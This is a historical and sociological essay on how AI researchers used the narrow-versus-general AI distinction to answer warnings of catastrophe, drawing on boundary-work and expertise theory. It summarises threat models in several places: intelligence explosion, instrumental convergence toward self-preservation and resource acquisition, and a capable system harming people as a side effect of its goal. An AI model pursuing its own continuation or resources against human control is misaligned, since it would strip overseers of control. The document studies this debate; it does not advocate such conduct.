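# How the distinction between narrow and general AI was used to dismiss warnings of catastrophe

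## What the dispute was about, and how sociologists study such disputes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in people. From about 2014, a number of scientists, philosophers and businesspeople warned publicly that such machines could one day cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many AI researchers and executives replied that existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system did one job. They said the danger came from general AI, which could do any intellectual task a person can, and which was either very far off or too vaguely defined to worry about. This was the standard reply for most of a decade. Then companies released language models that could translate, write programs and answer exam questions, and it became hard to maintain that existing AI was narrow.

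The dispute was partly about machines and partly about who had the authority to judge them. Computer science provides the terms for describing the machines, and sociologists of science had developed terms for disputes over authority long before anyone argued about AI.

### The terms

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot apply its ability to others. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. It could not play draughts or read a newspaper. Its strength came from searching enormous numbers of positions on chips that its engineers had designed only for chess. As Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) point out in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, chess software can now beat every human player, but its calculations have little in common with how people play.

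General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), would be able to do the full range of cognitive tasks a person can do. Part of the dispute is over the definition, including whether the machine must match an ordinary adult or the best expert in every field, and whether it needs a body. For most of the period, nobody on either side could name a system that qualified. Opinion is divided on the later candidates, large language models. In 2024, Bory and colleagues still classed every existing system as narrow, including language models. By then a single model could draft a contract and correct a computer program, which fits the label "domain-specific" only if everything people do with language counts as one domain.

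Some writers say "strong" and "weak" AI where others say "general" and "narrow". The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong" and "weak" AI in 1980 to discuss whether a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, which is a different question. A machine might do everything a person can do without having a mind in Searle's sense, and lacking one would not make it any safer.

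Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. No example exists. Deep Blue surpassed people only at chess, so it is not a limited form of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which explored ways AI could threaten human existence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) counts the book among the influential works on the subject.

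Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of civilisation. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of extinction or the permanent loss of human control. No AI system has done harm on this scale, so people who want a concrete comparison have to look outside AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that leading AI companies and scientists have used nuclear war as the comparison. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of disaster.

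### The argument from narrowness

The argument, in short, is that existing AI is narrow and general AI is remote, so catastrophic risk needs little or no attention now. Drawing this conclusion about priorities from premises about machines also requires assuming, among other things, that preparation can wait until general AI is close.

Someone who uses the argument against an opponent also makes a claim about who is qualified to judge AI. Suppose an astronomer warns that intelligent machines may escape human control, and an AI researcher replies that today's systems only play games and label photographs. Besides describing the systems, the researcher implies that the astronomer does not understand them, may have been misled by films, and should leave the matter to people who build them. An audience that accepts the reply may therefore also accept the researcher's view of whom to believe about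 AI.

One of these claims can be true while the other is false. The researcher may be right that every current system is narrow but wrong to think the astronomer doesn't know it. Or the astronomer may be as ignorant as the researcher supposes and still have identified a real danger. In practice, listeners tend to judge the two claims together, because few of them can inspect the machines themselves and they must decide whom to trust. Such a dispute is a credibility contest. In *Impure Science*, a study of AIDS research, Epstein (1996) defines credibility as the capacity to win supporters for an argument, to have it accepted as authoritative knowledge, and to come across as the sort of person who can speak the truth. Degrees, press coverage and a command of technical language can all provide credibility.

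### How scientists draw boundaries

Philosophers have long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms of scientific communities, such as organised scepticism. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Thomas Gieryn instead asked how scientists themselves draw the line when something practical depends on it, such as a grant or a university post. He used the term boundary-work for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science's methods, people or values, and so place some other activity outside science. They do this mainly when they address the public and politicians.

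His most detailed example is John Tyndall, who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and spent much of his career asking Victorian Britain to pay for science. Research careers were scarce, and Tyndall's friend Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that no amount of proficiency in biology was sure to provide "bread and cheese". Two different groups stood in Tyndall's way.

The first was the clergy. In national emergencies the government would ask the Church of England to call a day of prayer, as it did over cattle plague in 1865, cholera in 1866 and the Prince of Wales's typhoid in 1871. When the Prince recovered, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment that would compare death rates at one chosen hospital before and after the nation prayed for its patients. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious debate. Tyndall said that science was useful,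 while religion offered at most emotional comfort. He also said that science was empirical, because scientists check their theories against observed facts, and that it did not defer to old authorities.

Engineers and craftsmen gave Tyndall the opposite trouble. They had built the steam engine and the telegraph, many of them with little schooling, and plenty of Britons concluded that industry did not need scientists. Tyndall became scientific adviser on lighthouses in 1866 and resigned in protest in 1882 because the authorities preferred the engineers' advice. Against these rivals, he described science as theoretical. He said practical men observed and tinkered but did not understand why their methods worked: "The brewer learned from long experience the conditions, not the reasons, of success". He also said that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake, while mechanics sought money. He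 suggested that research did not need a practical use, asking his audience what the practical value of Homer's *Iliad* was.

So Tyndall described science as empirical when he contrasted it with religion and as theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering, and he treated the usefulness he had stressed in the first dispute as slightly vulgar in the second. Gieryn gives reasons for the switch. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that private industrialists could fund research and recover the cost from the profits. If profit was all that science had to offer, there was little case for public grants. Oxford and Cambridge were also educating a governing class, and were more likely to make room for a subject that trained the mind than for one that made people rich.

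The second case concerns phrenology, the doctrine that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties and that a trained examiner can read character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, much of the public considered its leading advocate, George Combe, a scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies set out to show that he wasn't. They accused him of putting a quasi-religious mission ahead of dispassionate inquiry. They also said his theories were too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced experiments that contradicted Combe's claim about the cerebellum and sexual activity, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The two sides also disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. Hamilton challenged him to name one practical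 anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the anatomists had made up their minds beforehand.

Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and he failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychology later absorbed some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, without anyone having to accept Combe as a scientist.

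Gieryn's third case was recent when he wrote. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was using openly published American research to build weapons. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel with members from science, industry and government reported on the problem. By Gieryn's account, the panel separated basic research in universities from its technological application. It argued that the government should leave basic research alone because it transmitted knowledge about nature and contributed very little to Soviet arms. The leaks, it said, came through equipment sales and espionage. Yet the panel also argued that America's technological lead rested on basic research, and hinted that the government should spend more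 on it. Both claims can be true, since basic knowledge becomes applied knowledge in time. But Gieryn is interested in how the panel sharply distinguished basic research from its application when discussing government control, then blurred the distinction when discussing funding.

The goal was different in each case. Tyndall wanted to extend scientists' authority into areas that clergymen and engineers held. The anatomists wanted to exclude a rival who claimed to be one of them, and a label such as "pseudo-scientist" is most useful for that purpose. The Academy's panel wanted to protect researchers' autonomy, so it placed responsibility for bad consequences on people outside the universities. Gieryn adds that scientists probably talk in the same way to separate disciplines and specialties within science. This point is useful for studying the AI dispute because some of the people who warned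 of catastrophe were AI researchers themselves.

Sociologists had two theories about why professions describe themselves as they do. One was that these descriptions are a response to strain, meaning contradictory demands built into the work. The other was that they are a way to advance the profession's interests. Gieryn uses both. Science is both theoretical and empirical, and both pure and applied, so a scientist can honestly describe it in several ways, and interests help determine which description the scientist gives on a particular occasion. Gieryn says explicitly that no one can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of bad faith.

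AI has had this kind of strain since its beginnings. According to Bory and colleagues, its researchers were often motivated by a vision of humanlike intelligence while they worked on programs for particular problems. Alan Turing opened his 1950 essay by asking whether machines can think, then replaced the question with a test of conversation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, apologised to his readers in 1961 for covering only more or less self-contained problem-solving programs, and looked ahead to something larger. An AI researcher could thus truthfully describe the field as a search for general intelligence or as a set of techniques for separate tasks. The first description attracts students and investors, while the second calms a worried public. If Gieryn's theory is right, researchers will have switched between the two depending on their audience, but showing this requires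 dated statements by named people. The theory applies equally to the people who issued the warnings, for whom the first description was more convenient.

### Who counts as an expert

The concept of boundary-work describes how people claim expertise but leaves open whether they have any. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that sociologists had avoided that question for too long. Their colleagues had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that official scientists need. But if sociologists refuse to distinguish experts from everybody else, they have no ground for limiting who decides a technical matter. And politicians cannot wait to find out who was right, since they usually have to act before scientists agree.

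Collins and Evans began with their own field, sociology. A sociologist who starts studying a group of physicists has no expertise in the physics. With time and effort, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough fluency in the field's language and reasoning to hold an interesting conversation with its members. The physicists have contributory expertise, which means they can do the work and add to it. Collins had spent years among scientists trying to detect gravitational waves, and a review in American Scientist describes him as the prototype of the interactional expert, who can discuss the subject convincingly but cannot perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

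Neither kind of expertise depends on certificates. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to advise on the sheep there. The local farmers knew how sheep behave on those hills and how rainwater moves across them. They had also farmed for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans, who take the case from the sociologist Brian Wynne, credit the farmers with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists' own. But the scientists were reluctant to listen, and the farmers lacked interactional expertise in the scientists' language. Someone able to translate might have helped them.

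To distinguish expertise from a stake in the outcome, Collins and Evans imagine that a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired the owners' right to a say about the sheep without learning anything about sheep. By the same reasoning, everybody has a political claim to be heard on a technology that might kill them, whatever they know about programming, but nobody has a technical claim merely because the danger is large.

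Collins and Evans do not always side with outsiders. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at speed into a flask for carrying nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras, and the flask survived. The board's chairman invited the public to conclude that the method of transport was safe. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. The presence of either could have made the collision worse. Collins and Evans argue that a smaller circle of judges would have reached a better verdict in this case. They have since described the paper as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

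Collins and Evans conclude that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism, so on this view a famous physicist who speaks about AI does so as a citizen. Vassilis Galanos, who studies expertise in AI, uses the term "expanding expert" for a person with standing in one field who speaks with authority on another. Collins and Evans also observe that scientists at some distance from a controversy tend to be more certain about it than those directly involved, because they get a simplified account. But AI researchers also lack special authority, on this view, when they go beyond the systems they build and make claims about what machines will do in thirty years or how societies cope with rare disasters. The specialism that covers the risk of an AI catastrophe might be machine learning, forecasting, the study of accidents, or some new field. Collins and Evans say that one must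 settle which fields are relevant before asking who is expert within them, but they admit to having almost nothing to say about how to do that.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, suggests how much that choice matters. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Many AI researchers may have dismissed a literature they had not read, and so lacked even interactional expertise in it. Or they may have thought the literature worthless and so not learned its jargon. The survey results fit either explanation. The survey also measures familiarity in the vocabulary of people who are worried, which a sceptic may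 regard as conceding the point in dispute. Still, skill in building AI clearly does not guarantee knowledge of the arguments about its dangers.

### How outsiders gain a hearing

Steven Epstein's history of the AIDS epidemic in the United States describes outsiders whom researchers did come to take seriously. In the late 1980s activists, many of them gay men with the disease or at risk of it, tried to change how researchers tested drugs. Few had scientific training. Mark Harrington of the New York chapter of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, had studied German critical theory and was writing scripts for a film company. He stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow members. Brenda Lein of San Francisco went through a foot-high stack of papers on one substance about ten times before it made sense to her.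 She went to meetings with "seven earrings in one ear and a Mohawk", but found that researchers took her seriously, however reluctantly, once she began to talk.

Learning the language was one of four routes to credibility that Epstein identifies. The activists also spoke for the patients whom researchers needed as volunteers. They combined moral arguments with methodological ones, saying that admitting more women and members of minorities to trials was fairer and made the findings apply to more people. Finally, they took sides in existing disagreements among the professionals. Many researchers wanted uniform groups of patients who took no other drugs, because this gave cleaner data. At one New York site, researchers following this approach screened 150 people with AIDS for a drug trial and found 3 who were eligible. Some biostatisticians already thought such rules needlessly strict, and the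 activists' support strengthened their position.

In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, adopted the activists' proposal to give promising drugs to patients outside the trials while the trials were still running. Douglas Richman, a prominent researcher, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for giving a lecture like the first one he heard from Harrington, but that Harrington went on to become "a very sophisticated, important contributor". In Collins and Evans's terms, the activists had added interactional expertise to what they knew from experience about patients' lives. However, *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in the same research programme, holds that interactional expertise is only rarely relevant when citizens intervene in technical decisions, and warns against using the term alone as a licence.

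The activists had much more influence over the testing of treatments than over the question of what causes AIDS. Epstein attributes this to their position as trial participants, which let them see how the trials went wrong but gave them no similar view of basic virology. People who warned about future AI were in an even weaker position, because AI laboratories did not need their consent to train models and nobody had first-hand experience of a superintelligence.

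The argument over the cause of AIDS also shows that a credential is little guarantee of being right. Peter Duesberg, an eminent molecular biologist working close to his own field, wrongly denied that HIV causes the disease. Joseph Sonnabend, a doctor who had also done research, had failed to win a hearing for his own unorthodox views after 1984. Duesberg's reputation won him one, but only after lay supporters publicised an article that his colleagues had ignored. Press coverage followed, and then space in leading scientific journals.

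Researchers have since studied the people who warn about AI in the same way. In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community, the network of researchers and donors concerned with catastrophic risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings: close-knit networks, a shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a large influence on policy for so small a group, and some risk that members come to think alike. That paper proposes a code of conduct to address these problems, so its authors have a reason to emphasise them. Even so, people who worry about AI can police the boundaries of their community as readily as sceptics can.

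### What these tools cannot do

In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn extended his cases to disputes such as cold fusion, and reported no stable criteria that separate science from non-science in all of them. In a 2008 chapter, he considered what this means for sociologists, using a trial in Pennsylvania. Parents had gone to court in 2005 to keep intelligent design, the doctrine that living things show the work of a designer, out of biology lessons in the town of Dover. Their lawyer described science as data and testable hypotheses. The school board's lawyer described it as a willingness to consider explanations even when they offend current opinion. The judge found that intelligent design is religion. Gieryn argued that a sociologist can examine what each description did for the side that offered it, but should not decide what is really scientific, and that the question of how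 species arise is one for biologists.

Showing how a claim served its speaker therefore does not show that the claim is false. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, but it is still true that phrenologists cannot read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The historian Steven Shapin found that what Edinburgh's brain scientists saw in the brain corresponded to their position in local politics. Collins and Evans remark that nobody should infer from this that the scientists ought to have consulted local politicians about the structure of the brain.

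Motives matter to a listener who has only testimony to go on. Collins and Evans list, among the things a person without technical knowledge can reasonably ask, whether a claim looks suspiciously self-serving. An AI executive who dismisses warnings of catastrophe has products to sell, and the director of a charity that predicts catastrophe has donations to raise, so a sensible listener discounts both a little and looks for evidence that does not depend on either. But knowing a speaker's motives doesn't help the listener judge how far a chess computer is from a general intelligence. Somebody has to look at how the machines work to find that out.

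## To 2015: A field working on narrow problems meets warnings from outside

The founders of AI set out to build general systems. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College on getting computers to "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months. A few years later Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon named one of their programs the General Problem Solver, and in 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do.

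### How the field became narrow

The General Problem Solver could manage logic exercises and puzzles once someone had translated them into symbols, but little else, because the number of possible steps grew too quickly as problems got larger. The mathematician James Lighthill made this growth a central complaint in his review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council in the early 1970s. He saw promise in automation for particular industrial purposes and in computer models of the nervous system, but very little in the general robotics that researchers hoped would connect the two. Support for AI in Britain fell sharply afterwards, and in the United States the Defense Department's research agency moved its money towards projects with a military use. Support collapsed again about fifteen years later. Companies had bought expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists,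 and found them expensive to maintain and useless on cases the rules did not cover.

Researchers call these two periods the AI winters. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, dates them to the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, but thinks the name is misleading because work on applications continued through both. On Galanos's account, researchers had exaggerated what they could deliver soon, while funders wanted industrial or military benefits and had no interest in artificial brains. A scientific project to build machines that think like people slowly became a much more restricted technology.

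Researchers could measure progress on the restricted version. From the late 1980s the American defence agency gave competing speech-recognition teams the same recordings to transcribe and compared their error rates. Other specialties adopted similar tests for translation, handwriting and the recognition of objects in photographs. A researcher could show a funder a falling error rate, but nobody had a comparable number for general intelligence. Looking back in 2017, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote in *AI People and Society*, published in the journal Science, that AI had "matured into subdisciplines", a description that people who still wanted to build a general intelligence would have found too flattering.

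John Searle drew a separate distinction, between strong and weak AI, in the period between the two AI winters. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and argued from this that the right program is not enough to give a computer a mind. Later writers also used "strong AI" to mean general AI, which made it easy to respond to questions about what machines might do by talking about whether they would be conscious, as several people did in 2015.

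The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and in the early 2000s Shane Legg suggested it without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg proposed it to his former employer Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, as the title of a book about machines with broad abilities. The book came out in 2007, a series of conferences on the subject began the next year, and in 2010 Legg co-founded the company DeepMind.

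Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was meanwhile using "narrow AI" for systems that do one intelligent thing in one setting. Both terms spread among people who wanted general AI and thought the rest of the field had given up on it. They meant "narrow" as a criticism, but ten years later researchers they had criticized were using the word to reassure the public.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

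By then there was already a warning to respond to. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better at it than any person could design a still better machine, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument. They wrote for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that aimed to prevent such an explosion from ending in catastrophe. Kurzweil had a much larger audience for an optimistic version of the same idea, which he called the singularity.

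In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, commissioned a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its terms of reference were to address, in AAAI's words, "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Tom Dietterich, who all later featured in the replies to the warnings of 2014.

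Horvitz and Selman published the findings in August 2009 as an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and turning attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on, including privacy, legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and malicious software that learns about its victims.

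The report says more about who holds the worrying views than about why those views are wrong. It attributes them to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, and contrasts these groups with "the panel of experts". The closest it comes to an argument is about the pace of progress. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, but Horvitz and Selman explain that the comparison is limited. The biologists had needed to respond urgently to a sudden new ability to modify genes, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful" progress, at a pace its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing.

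Slow progress is a reason not to hurry, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion is improbable. The panel seems to have recognised this, since some members wanted technical work to define the idea better and estimate its likelihood. It was odd to recommend that research and also recommend outreach about the "low likelihood" of the outcome before the research had been done. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who was not on the panel, later summarised its main conclusion as that the technology was too far off to be of present concern, which is more defensible than the report's claim.

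The report draws its line between experts and everybody else, which is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, rather than between narrow and general AI. That line did not hold even within the panel, since some members were more worried than the public summary suggested. David McAllester, a member whose research had influenced the chess program Deep Blue, has said that machines will inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and has called this an incredibly dangerous scenario. Horvitz told National Public Radio that he had mixed feelings, and that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small.

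### The interviews on LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute founded the community blog LessWrong in 2009. Many of its readers took the risk from AI seriously and knew that most AI researchers did not. From 2011 to 2013 one reader, Alexander Kruel, emailed researchers to ask what they thought. In his standard message, which Gyrodiot (2020) reprints in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he said that he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate academic awareness of the subject. Several researchers declined, one of them saying he was a roboticist and not a futurist.

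*Kruel AI Interviews*, by AI Impacts, counts 37 people who took part. Twenty gave full numerical answers about timing, and their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2070. Yet most respondents found it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction. Pat Hayes, a veteran of research on knowledge and reasoning in machines, put the probability at "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." The sample was small and self-selected, and a large share of it worked explicitly on general AI, which probably made the estimated dates earlier. Still, half of those who gave dates thought human-level AI had at least an even chance of arriving within about 25 years, so the respondents who were unworried cannot all have been so because they thought it was far off.

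Paul Cohen, who directed a school of information science at the University of Arizona, gave this reason to Kruel in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. He said the fundamental lesson of sixty years of AI was that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". In his view, researchers could build highly specialised assistants and keep the ethical decisions for themselves, but could go no further without solving vision, language and reasoning. Cohen was also sure that a machine that could read with understanding would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. He thus accepted much of what the Singularity Institute feared, and rejected the worry only because the first step was "still well beyond our grasp". His argument rested entirely on AI being narrow, and would stop being reassuring once a machine could understand what it read.

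In Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, who worked on machines that learn by trial and error, complained that after every demonstration of a learning robot, somebody asked whether it was the first step toward Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compared this to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. He thought society lacked enough technical understanding to evaluate the risks, and he did not want scientists merely to assure people that everything was fine.

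LessWrong's readers were not reassured either. One refused to count the answers as expert opinion, writing that narrow AI was "a completely different subject" from general AI and that experts were notorious for overestimating how far their knowledge carried into loosely related fields. The reader would have found it far more alarming to hear Hayes's opinion from an influential researcher in general AI. Sceptics would soon be saying that people who did not build AI could not judge its dangers, but this reader used the distinction against AI researchers, arguing that those who built narrow AI could not judge general AI.

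Readers had wondered whether Hayes knew the mathematical theories of ideal learning machines, which some of them thought essential to the subject. He replied by email that he did, but considered them irrelevant to actual AI practice. As far as he could tell, general AI had achieved nothing, and he suspected that it existed as a field only because its members were frustrated that real experts did not find their dystopias plausible. Each side had now defined the relevant expertise in a way that excluded the other.

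The reader's argument has some force, since on Collins and Evans's view scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. But by the same argument nobody had special authority on general AI, because nobody had built one and so nobody had contributory expertise in it. The people trying to build one disagreed about the risk. Legg ranked AI first among the risks to humanity this century. Pei Wang, another researcher in general AI, gave even odds of success by 2030, yet compared the demand for proof of safety to asking the Wright brothers to prove an aeroplane safe before building one. Another of Kruel's readers, tired of the lack of charity toward the interviewees, pointed out that the interviewees almost certainly knew more about technical questions than their critics did.

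Another comment, under Littman's interview, questioned whether an AI had to be general to be dangerous. People had once thought that chess required human-level intelligence, but it didn't. The commenter suggested that perhaps destroying the world didn't require it either, and that a narrow AI good enough at physics and engineering could do it. If so, calling a system narrow would not show that it was safe.

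### The warnings of 2014

Until 2014 few people outside these circles had heard any of this. That February an analyst from GiveWell, a charity that researches where donations do the most good, spoke about the risks of AI with Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he acknowledges that the worry had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. He also describes his colleagues as defensive. They had invested their careers in the benefits of AI, and some took any talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology. In the late 1990s he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most people in the field did not want to discuss what would happen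 if they succeeded.

Russell gave two reasons for no longer waiting. Progress had accelerated in many parts of AI, and a small improvement in an algorithm could now be worth billions of dollars to a company, so competition would advance the technology faster than regulators could respond. He also thought safety was in his colleagues' interest, because society would tolerate such a powerful technology only if it seemed safe, as with nuclear power.

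On 1 May Russell made the case to the public with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who becomes a computer, was in cinemas. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that this could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They pointed to self-driving cars, Siri and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as symptoms of an arms race in information technology. They used these examples, all of them narrow systems, to show how fast the field was moving, but a reader could fairly object that a series of separate successes does not show that anyone is getting closer to a general intelligence.

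The article then recommended four organisations that studied the problem, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the centre's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it announced the article. Tegmark had just helped to found another of the four, the Future of Life Institute. The article was therefore supporting a cause as well as reporting an assessment, though none of this was secret, and people who think a danger is serious tend to join organisations that study it.

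Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. Bostrom thought machines might one day surpass people in every field, perhaps very quickly, and asked what they would do then. His answer relied on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine might pursue something as pointless as making paperclips. The second, called instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore harm people without any malice. Bostrom did not claim that such a machine was imminent.

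Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that the development of full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In the same interview he called the primitive forms of AI that already existed very useful, so he was drawing the distinction between existing and full AI that critics would later accuse him of missing.

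Musk also distinguished narrow AI from general AI, but he made a much stronger claim. In November he wrote in a comment on the website Edge that progress was incredibly fast and that he was not referring to narrow AI. He expected something seriously dangerous to happen within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site. The reply that general AI was remote directly addressed his forecast, and no catastrophe had happened when the ten years ran out. But Bostrom and Russell had not defended Musk's timetable.

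### Intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni, who had left the University of Washington to run the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published one of the first replies in December 2014. He said the frightening picture of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". People assumed that a smart computer would develop goals and a will of its own, he argued, but being smart was entirely different from having either. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, which Ramez Naam wrote for the economics blog Marginal Revolution in May 2015, quotes the passage first in a list of researchers who were not worried.

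This argument does not depend on existing systems being narrow. If it is sound, it also applies to a general AI, which could answer any question and want nothing. Bostrom would have agreed that intelligence does not bring particular goals with it, since that was his own first claim, but he worried about the goals people would supply. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, addressed the point the same month in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He wrote that nobody serious expected a computer to "wake up" and turn malicious. The concern was that a highly capable machine would carry out plans to achieve whatever goal it had, and could wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all the available resources.

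The disagreement is therefore about whether people will build machines that make and carry out plans. In his talk with GiveWell, Russell had said that a superintelligent program that could only judge whether a statement was true would be less dangerous than one that made decisions, because people would still have to choose whether to act on its judgments. But he expected programs that made decisions to offer greater benefits as well as greater risks. In the passage quoted, Etzioni explains why a clever machine need not be autonomous, but he gives no reason to think that companies would refrain from selling autonomous ones.

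By 2016 Etzioni was relying on narrowness more directly. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said the field had produced only "narrow savants that can do one little thing super well". He supported this with a good test. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could take an ordinary eighth-grade science exam, and none of the more than 780 teams that tried scored above 60 per cent, even on the multiple-choice questions. He conceded that AI might spell doom over a thousand years, but did not want this to distract anyone from concerns about jobs and weapons. His premise about existing machines was sound when he stated it, but in 2019 his own institute's software scored above 90 per cent on a comparable exam.

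### Dietterich and Horvitz

The most careful reply came from Dietterich, by then the president of AAAI, and Horvitz, who had convened the panel. They first published it in January 2015 as *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog of an American computing research body. A full version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, followed in October in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the largest society of computer scientists.

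They granted that AI had made slow and steady progress on "wedges" of intelligence, such as speech recognition, computer vision and planning, but saw "surprisingly little progress" on the general kind that most people have in mind when they hear the term. They observed that the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival came "mostly from outside of computer science". They also gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which the panel's interim report had not done. Computer scientists have found that for many problems in learning and reasoning, the computation required grows enormously as the problem gets larger. A machine that redesigned itself would run into the same limits, however clever it was.

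This constraint is real, but it does not show how capable a machine could become. The limits generally concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and people get by with approximations. A machine might approximate much better than people can and still be far from the mathematical limits. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that nobody had explored the possibility formally, and allowed that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability.

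Dietterich and Horvitz then listed five nearer-term risks that they wanted computer scientists to concentrate on: programming errors, cyberattacks, the awkward handover of control between people and machines, the effect of automation on jobs and wages, and what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. An example of the last is a self-driving car that is told to get to the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour without regard for pedestrians. They wrote in Communications of the ACM that many of the stories about superintelligence out of control are variations on this theme, which is close to what Muehlhauser had said. They thought the remedy was to build machines that work out what people intend and stop to ask when unsure, and they treated this as a problem for existing research.

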